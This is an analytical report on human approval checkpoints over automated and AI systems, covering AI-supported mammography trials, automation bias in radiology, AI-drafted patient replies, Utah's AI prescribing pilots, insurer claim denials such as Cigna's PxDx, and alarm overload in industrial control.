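Gommers and colleagues put the catch rate at 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Both figures count only cancers found within about two years, 420 in the first group and 355 in the second. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the second group probably had about as many cancers as the first, with some still undiscovered. Some of these will turn out to be dangerous, but others would never have caused any trouble, and treating those does harm, so the 76 extra cancers caught at screening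 in the AI group do not amount to 76 women saved. Radiologists in that group found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 45 in the other group.

In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. MASAI therefore compared AI support with something like the nurses' primed check, and two independent readers might have been harder to outperform. All the scans also went to one hospital unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience.

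### Where the cancers were

Lång and colleagues reported results by risk score for the first 80,033 women in the trial. The last column uses the same assumed $2 per reading.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Reading cost per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | $10,200 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | $420 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | $55 |

The highest-scoring 7% of scans contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. A second reading of those scans is well worth the money, but for the lowest-scoring scans it would have cost at least another $10,200 per cancer, even if it had found as many cancers as the first reading.

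Sorting the scans also changes how people read them. About one high-risk scan in 14 contained a cancer, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Lång and colleagues counted on this, expecting radiologists who knew the score to recall women more readily after a high score and less readily after a low one. The trial can't show how many of the extra cancers were found because of that change in threshold and how many because of the marks on the scans, since the AI group had both.

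For the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 189 of 490 women, so they did not simply follow the program. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false positive rate that access to the scores did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate does not show whether radiologists missed cancers because they trusted low scores too much. The interval cancers are better evidence on that point, and they are also reassuring. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could come to rely on the program too much over time.

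### Scans that nobody reads

If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, the number of readings would have fallen by another 66%, and radiologists would have missed six of the 244 cancers they found. MASAI doesn't show that this would be safe, because a radiologist read every one of those scans and the six are only the cancers that the radiologist noticed. Some recalls also depended on information that a program analyzing only the scan wouldn't have. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls followed symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump.

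Researchers in Spain went further in a trial of 31,301 women, letting software class low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial's abstract, republished by France's Institut national du cancer. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy found 15% more cancers than ordinary double reading but also recalled almost 15% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so false alarms must also have risen by about 15%, unlike in Sweden.

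Every scan in the Spanish trial also went through ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone, and the researchers could count the cancers radiologists found in scans the software had rated low-risk. A hospital that stops reading low-risk scans can no longer make that comparison. If a new X-ray machine made the software less accurate, the hospital might learn of it only years later, from a rise in interval cancers. Having radiologists read a random sample of the low-risk scans would reveal the problem sooner, but at a rate of one cancer in 5,000 scans, the sample would have to be very large.

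### Seeing the machine's answer first

The Swedish radiologists had a program that was usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such a program is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a rating for each scan that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

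Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

Combining these figures gives each group's accuracy on the 40 scans. The suggestions were right for 28 of them, or 70%. The radiologists could correct any suggestion, and the inexperienced ones were right on about 62% of the scans, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have been more accurate than review by the first two groups and about as accurate as review by the third.

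The danger in practice is probably smaller than those numbers suggest. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time. A radiologist can also choose the wrong point on the scale and still make the right decision about further tests. But reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious when mistakes are rarer. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones and did not test the same radiologists without suggestions, so difficult scans may have caused some of the errors.

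*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers called scans unremarkable 63% of the time when unaided, but 23% of the time when the AI had marked something harmless on the same scans. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With so few readers, experience may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

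The unaided readings matter because people also make mistakes without help. Inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 37% of these harmless scans on their own and in 77% with the false marks, so the marks account for about 40 of the 77 percentage points. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts a trainee as biased whenever the answer matches the model's wrong one. Some trainees would have given that answer anyway, so this count is an upper limit on the model's influence.

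In the Swedish procedure, radiologists read the high-scoring scans before looking at the AI's marks, but they already knew the score, so their check was partly independent.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

Many American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' written questions, which doctors then edit and send. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

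More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity can't explain these misses. A more likely reason is that a faulty reply can still read well, and doctors notice an omission only if they think of what is missing. The doctors were also answering simulated messages, so a careless reply could not harm a patient.

Editing a draft did not prove that a doctor had checked it. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. They missed the error in about 67%, so they must have edited roughly another quarter and left the error in. A clinic that tracked how often its doctors edit drafts would see changes to about 60% of the faulty ones and could easily conclude that they had caught nearly twice as many errors as they had.

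Drafts save little time, about 20 seconds per reply, New York University researchers found, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If 1% of drafts contained an error that matters and doctors missed two-thirds of those, the clinic would save 50 minutes of doctors' time for each error that reached a patient. That saving would not justify a wrong dose, but using drafts could still be worthwhile if doctors make as many errors when they write from scratch, which the experiment did not measure.

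Drafts that nobody needs also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

More recent evidence is mostly about the quality of AI drafts, not how carefully doctors check them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, adds that the drafts were often too long and skipped follow-up questions. The researchers measured how closely drafts matched what doctors would write, which shows how much editing the drafts need but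 not how many errors a busy doctor would miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested automation bias from models that generate text or images. There is therefore no good estimate of the share of errors doctors catch when they review output from the newest language models. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

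### When people and AI do better together

Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did worse with the suggestions than the suggestions alone, and this turns out to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as a standardized difference:

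g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

Compared with people alone, the combination did better by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, it did worse by 0.23. The average hides large differences:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two |
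|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Showing the AI's explanations or confidence levels had no clear effect.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, while the AI alone again scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

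Approving or refusing a request is a choice among fixed options, and in over 95% of these human–AI systems a person made the final decision. The results are therefore discouraging for checkpoints where the AI is more accurate than the person, as Anthropic's classifier was for plainly dangerous commands. But the experiments measured average performance, and a hospital may accept slightly lower accuracy overall if its doctors stop the few mistakes that would kill someone. The doctor may also have information that the system lacks, as with the Swedish women who had found a lump.

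Vaccaro and colleagues think that people and AI would do better if each took the parts of a job they were best at. Only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether this is true. MASAI, which was not among them, comes close to this arrangement. The program sorted the scans by risk, and radiologists gave second readings to those it rated highest-risk.

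Most of the AI in this literature is old. The 106 experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and few involved generative AI. MASAI tested a program that was already in use in April 2021. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, covering 420 papers on generative AI only. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The 0.35 comes from the minority of experiments that tested the AI by itself. It is somewhat worse than the 0.23 reported in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is too early to conclude that people have become more of a hindrance.

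In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced. If newer models beat people at more tasks, more checkpoints will fall into the table's last row, where giving a person the final say tends to lower the average.

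### Utah's first 100 patients

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that reduces physician oversight in stages as an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Only the first stage is an approval checkpoint, with a physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients. A physician then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

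The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician paid $100 an hour spends two minutes on a prescription, the review costs $3.33, or two-thirds of the first month's fee. The company therefore has a strong reason to move past the first stage.

How much can 100 approvals reveal? Suppose the physician finds no errors. If p is the true error rate, the chance of that is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting it to 5%, the usual threshold for ruling something out, gives:

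p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A system that prescribes wrongly for 3% of patients could still pass, and one that does so for 1% would have a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 patients. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit on the estimated error rate falls to about 0.6%.

This assumes that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only a third, as with the drafted messages, 100 clean approvals are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 9%. Prescriptions from a short list may be easier to check than free text, but the physician still sees the machine's answer first.

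The weekly sample is even weaker as a warning. If it contained 20 prescriptions and the physician caught every error in them, an error rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors in 82% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5% after a software update, the first week's sample would contain no errors about 36% of the time.

For acne, this may be good enough. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which rules out dangerous pills such as isotretinoin. That limit probably protects patients from the worst harm better than checking any sample could.

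An earlier Utah pilot carries more risk. It lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then review a random 10%, leaving the other 90% unreviewed. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 250, the error rate could still be about 1.2%, which could be far too high for a drug with dangerous side effects.

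Both pilots could yield more information from the same number of reviews if the physician chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. The disagreements would then include ordinary differences in judgment as well as errors, and a second physician would have to tell them apart.

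## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials

Health insurers in the United States also employ doctors to approve software's recommendations, but these are often recommendations to refuse payment. Insurers check treatments at two points. Under prior authorization, a doctor needs the insurer's approval before giving the treatment. In claims review, the insurer decides afterward whether to pay the bill.

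Doctors' reviews of insurance denials and programmers' reviews of commands are both approval checkpoints, but insurers have an unusual incentive to refuse. A programmer who refuses a harmless command delays their own work, whereas when an insurer refuses a treatment that a patient needs, the insurer or the employer behind the plan saves money and the patient bears most of the harm.

### Paperwork and waiting

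The American Medical Association, a doctors' group that campaigns to limit prior authorization, surveyed 1,000 physicians in 2024. The physicians reported an average of 39 prior authorization requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. That is 20 minutes per request, which costs the clinic about $33 at $100 an hour. Of the physicians surveyed, 93% said that prior authorization delayed care.

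The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* cites a survey in which a third of physicians said that insurers often or always denied their requests. The hospital group CommonSpirit told Modern Healthcare that insurers had initially denied it $3 billion in billed charges. The group's real loss is smaller, because hospitals usually bill far more than insurers pay and insurers later reverse some denials.

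Doctors and hospitals have a stake in these figures, and angry doctors may be more likely to answer a survey. Administrative data show a lower denial rate. Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's own insurance for older people, reported refusing 6.4% of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. At that rate, a doctor who sends 39 requests a week would still get two or three refusals a week, and might well call that "often".

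If each request costs a clinic $33 and insurers refuse 6.4% of them, clinics spend about $520 on requests for each refusal. That is a reasonable price for preventing a useless $20,000 operation, but it is more than many blood tests cost.

Insurers now have less time to decide. According to POZ, since January 2026 most public-sector plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.

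### What successful appeals reveal

In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. It would be a mistake to conclude that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong, because people appealed only 11.7% of them. For every 1,000 refusals, the numbers were roughly:

| Outcome | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 96 |
| Appealed and upheld | 21 |
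| Never appealed | 883 |

Appealed cases are a selected sample because doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. Some patients give up on a strong case because they are too ill or don't know that they can appeal. Doctors who do appeal often add documents missing from the original request. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong refusal, the share of refusals that were wrong could range from 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the 883 unappealed refusals were wrong.

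A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 prior authorization refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18% of refused payments. These figures are older than the appeal data but much better estimates of how often insurers' refusals are wrong.

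### The case for checking

Insurers have a reasonable argument for checking treatments, because doctors paid for each service earn more by providing more. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that Medicare's administrators cite an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. Even if that estimate is too high, some patients undergo procedures that can hurt them and are unlikely to help.

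The best evidence that the checks save money comes from prescription drugs. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg et al., 2023) uses Medicare's random assignment of some low-income patients to drug plans to measure the effects of prior authorization. Prior authorization cut use of the restricted drugs by about 27%. It saved $96 per patient per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken a restricted drug took a related one, and the other half took none. These figures don't show how many of the patients who went without a drug needed it.

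### Medicare's pilot

Until 2026, traditional Medicare rarely required approval in advance. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of its spending on outpatient and doctors' services went to care that required it in 2023. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) extended the requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to procedures such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Private companies review the requests using AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

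Neprash and Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months, in a study published in JAMA in October 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives these changes in use:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
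| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row changed much less, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop. The data include patients without Medicare, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. But the effect weakened in the second three months, and Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. The pilot reduced treatment, as any obstacle would, but it is unknown what share of unnecessary treatment it caught.

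The savings may also be modest at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the pilot's services. Spending on them has grown largely because their prices rose, and prior authorization doesn't lower prices.

Medicare's letters document long delays. Hanson reports that in February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. In April, hospitals in Washington State said patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. These figures come from a survey of 16 hospitals, released by a senator who opposes the pilot.

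Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, include reports of patient harm. Hanson cautions that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed. EFF also found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. As with approval rates elsewhere, these figures could reflect careless refusals or many bad requests.

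The payment rules are a stronger reason for concern. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that will seldom happen if appeals are as rare as in Medicare Advantage. EFF reports that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. A company that increased its savings by a fifth by refusing more requests, and took the full 10% cut for poor quality, would still earn 8% more than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

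Congress may end the pilot early. The law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has approved a ban on spending for it.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

The clinicians in Medicare's pilot have to review each denial, but such reviews can be cursory. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

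The system is called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". For certain tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each one. After a test, the clinic sends a bill with codes for the test and the diagnosis. The software pays if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors to sign the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

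*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit against Cigna, records the company's position that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. But ProPublica also reported that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, there would have been an average of 9.5 seconds for each claim.

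At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Cigna allowed far more time for prior authorization. Its early 2022 dashboards listed four minutes per case, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. At that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

The speed made it profitable to refuse small claims. For the insurer or its client, the sum is:

gain per refusal = price × (1 − share of refusals reversed on appeal) − cost of refusing

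Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to PxDx and estimated that the change would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary denial costs $200, denying these claims that way would lose money, but in a batch the doctor's time costs only about three cents per claim. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials, so even if every appeal succeeded, it would keep about $128 per denial, whether or not the denials were correct.

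The doctor at this checkpoint is supposed to catch wrong denials. One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the patient's file and found that the test was justified. A doctor who sees only mismatched codes can't catch such an error, even with four minutes to review the case.

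### Cigna's defense

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers only about 50 cheap tests and procedures and that nobody is denied care, because the patient has already had the treatment. It added that clinics in its network should not bill patients for claims refused this way. In a longer statement, Cigna said the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, clinics can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and the savings go to Cigna's clients.

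If the 94% payment rate applies to early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. Paying the other 4.7 million without a doctor's review is sensible. But the payment rate doesn't show how often doctors overruled the software when it proposed a denial, and Cigna's statements don't give that number.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor has little to add when a published policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses. If so, the company could openly let software deny those claims and have its doctors review appeals and a random sample of denials. That would be more honest than putting a doctor's signature on every denial letter, though Cigna's plans and California law may not allow it.

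### The lawsuits

Cigna customers sued the company in California in 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other claims after Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills.

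The judge let two other claims proceed. One concerns plans that promise a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that PxDx met this promise because doctors signed the denials. The judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The other relies on a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software.

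At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved that the reviews took 1.2 seconds or broke the law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposes a March 2027 deadline for finishing the written arguments over whether the case can become a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

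### What the law requires of the reviewer

California passed a stricter law in 2024, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to judge medical necessity, so Cigna could not avoid the law by calling PxDx simple software. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. A doctor who never opens the file would apparently break that rule. The act also lets regulators inspect the software. However, federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

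Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand that a human intervene. European data protection authorities have said that a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Batch signatures like those reported at Cigna would probably fail that test. But a patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor has little reason to suspect that the decision was automated.

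Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay alert to automation bias. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most uses that the act lists as high-risk. The list includes pricing life and health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public health benefits, but it doesn't clearly include a private insurer's refusal of a claim. Software that only applies rules written by people, as Cigna describes PxDx, may not count as AI under the act.

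None of the three laws sets a minimum review time. To detect a 1.2-second review, a regulator would have to ask for records of when each doctor opened a file and signed the decision. Cigna already had evidence of fast reviews in the monthly scorecards it sent its medical directors, which showed how many PxDx cases they had handled, but the public learned of this evidence from journalists.

A minimum review time would be easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a file open for four minutes without reading it. Regulators could instead require insurers to plant claims wrongly flagged for denial among the real ones, as airports do with fake threats, and to report how many of those denials their doctors refuse to sign.

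## Operators, alarms and automatic shutdown in industrial control

The process in a refinery, a nuclear reactor or a power grid keeps changing while the operator thinks, unlike an insurance claim, which stays the same whether a doctor takes four minutes or forty to review it. Engineers in these industries decide which actions should wait for a person largely by working out how long that person would have.

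### From regulation to trips

For example, a controller on a tank of flammable liquid might read the level continually and adjust a valve to keep the tank half full, without anyone approving the adjustments. If the level climbs to 80%, an alarm sounds. The operator presses a key to acknowledge it, works out why the level is rising and acts to stop it. Some remedies, such as starting a large pump, need a second click to confirm. If the level reaches 95%, a separate system with its own sensors closes the inlet without human approval. Engineers call this last step a trip.

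Only the confirmation is an approval checkpoint, because the action waits until the operator approves it. When an alarm sounds, the process continues toward the danger unless the operator intervenes, and acknowledging the alarm only silences it. A trip stops the process automatically, much as a trading firm's automatic limit blocks orders.

A needless trip is expensive because restarting a refinery unit can take days, so designers often fit three sensors and set the trip to act only when at least two read high. If each sensor reads falsely high 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two do so at once only about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01²). The tank also stays protected if one sensor misses a real rise. But three identical sensors in the same dirty pipe can fail together, as Citibank's three approvers did.

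### How long the operator has

An alarm is useful only if the operator has time to act on it:

time to respond = time from alarm to harm − time the remedy takes to work

If a tank would overflow 20 minutes after the alarm and the remedy takes 12 minutes to work, the operator has 8 minutes to notice, diagnose and act. If that is too short, designers can set the alarm at a lower level, which produces more false alarms, or rely on an automatic shutdown instead.

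Nuclear regulators are stricter. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to handle faults that need action within about 30 minutes, and German rules use the same figure. Operators may act sooner, but designers can't count on it. The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, is more flexible. The time it allows before operators are assumed to act depends on the type of accident, and a plant can claim a quicker response if its crews show in timed trials that they can act that fast with time to spare.

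Most of the thirty minutes is for diagnosing the problem, since the response itself may take only a few button presses. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators mistakenly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. The reactor was in fact short of water, and part of the core melted.

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis, which assigns a catch rate to each safeguard. By convention, an operator responding to an alarm is credited with at most 90%, and only if there is enough time to respond. An automatic trip can be credited with 99% or more if the company builds and tests it to a higher standard. If a tank would otherwise overflow once a year, the operator alone would reduce that to once in 10 years, and the operator and a 99% trip together would reduce it to once in 1,000 years, provided that they fail independently.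 The 90% is a planning assumption that depends on the operator noticing the alarm.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down all except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Operators had hours to respond but missed the critical alarm.

A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, filled the vessel and escaped into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it overfilled a drum meant to separate liquid from gas, and surged into a corroded pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

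Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had under five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act. The priority labels gave little help because the system classed 87% of its alarms as high priority. The alarms the operators missed included one for a high level in the flare drum.

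The operators could have discovered the false valve reading from other instruments. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have shown that liquid was building up, but they had no screen that made this comparison easy. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the lack of a process overview on the control panel among the failures, along with attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down.

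Another failure was that the refinery had changed how it emptied the flare drum without properly assessing the change. High-capacity pumping, a protective measure, no longer started automatically. An operator had to find one alarm among hundreds and then set up the pumping by hand.

HSE recommended displays that show the condition of the whole process, including the balance of what flows in and out. It wanted safety-critical alarms to stand out from the others, and no more alarms than an operator can monitor. It also recommended that a plant's safety should not ultimately rest on someone responding to an alarm.

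An automatic shutdown triggered by the level in the flare drum would have met that last recommendation. If a needless shutdown cost £500,000 in lost production, the refinery could have accepted up to 96 of them for each such explosion prevented, counting only the cost of rebuilding.

### How many alarms are too many

*EEMUA 191*, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, first appeared in 1999 and is still the usual reference. It gives these benchmarks for one operator during normal running:

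| Average alarm rate | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 per 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| 1 per 5 minutes | Manageable |
| 1 per 2 minutes | Likely too demanding |
| More than 1 per minute | Very likely unacceptable |

Under the guide, fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably lead operators to stop using the alarm system. The American standard *ISA-18.2* has similar figures. It sets about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. A flood starts at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and an operator should spend less than 1% of the time in one. The final rate at Milford Haven was 250 alarms in 10 minutes.

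These benchmarks come mostly from experience and plant surveys, including Bransby and Jenkinson's *The Management of Alarm Systems* (1998), which HSE commissioned. The boundaries between the categories are approximate because they are not based on catch rates measured at different alarm rates.

The queueing model from the start of the report gives a rough check. If each alarm takes four minutes to deal with and alarms arrive at random, on average once every 10 minutes, the average alarm waits less than 3 minutes. If they arrive every 5 minutes, the average wait is 16 minutes. That may be "manageable" for a blocked filter, but not for a vessel that overflows in 10 minutes. If they arrive every 2 minutes, the operator can never catch up and has to start ignoring alarms. The number of AI agents one person can supervise is limited in the same way.

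Real plants have often been far above the benchmarks. *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design* (Izadi, Shah and colleagues, 2009) reprinted a comparison by Matrikon, which sold alarm software. Operators received an average of 6 alarms per 10 minutes in oil and gas, 9 in petrochemicals and 8 in power generation, with peaks of 220, 180 and 350. Matrikon had an interest in showing a problem, and plants that already had one were more likely to ask for its help. The figures are also old, but even half these averages would be well above the benchmark.

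Removing alarms is often easier than it sounds because a few badly set ones can produce much of the total, just as eleven pop-ups accounted for nearly half of all overrides at the Mayo Clinic. A common cause is a sensor reading that hovers around its limit and sets off the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers can fix this by requiring the reading to fall well below the limit before the alarm can sound again.

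### What pilots consented to

Fewer alarms leave operators more time for the actions they have to confirm, but operators also need to know what an action will do to confirm it sensibly. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Management by consent puts an approval checkpoint on each action the automation proposes. They had found in an earlier survey that pilots generally preferred this arrangement.

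Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out a sensible instruction in the wrong way. Pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure.

They did worst when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. On some aircraft, for example, entering a new runway can also erase altitude limits the pilot typed in earlier. A pilot who checks only that the runway is correct will miss the erased limits.

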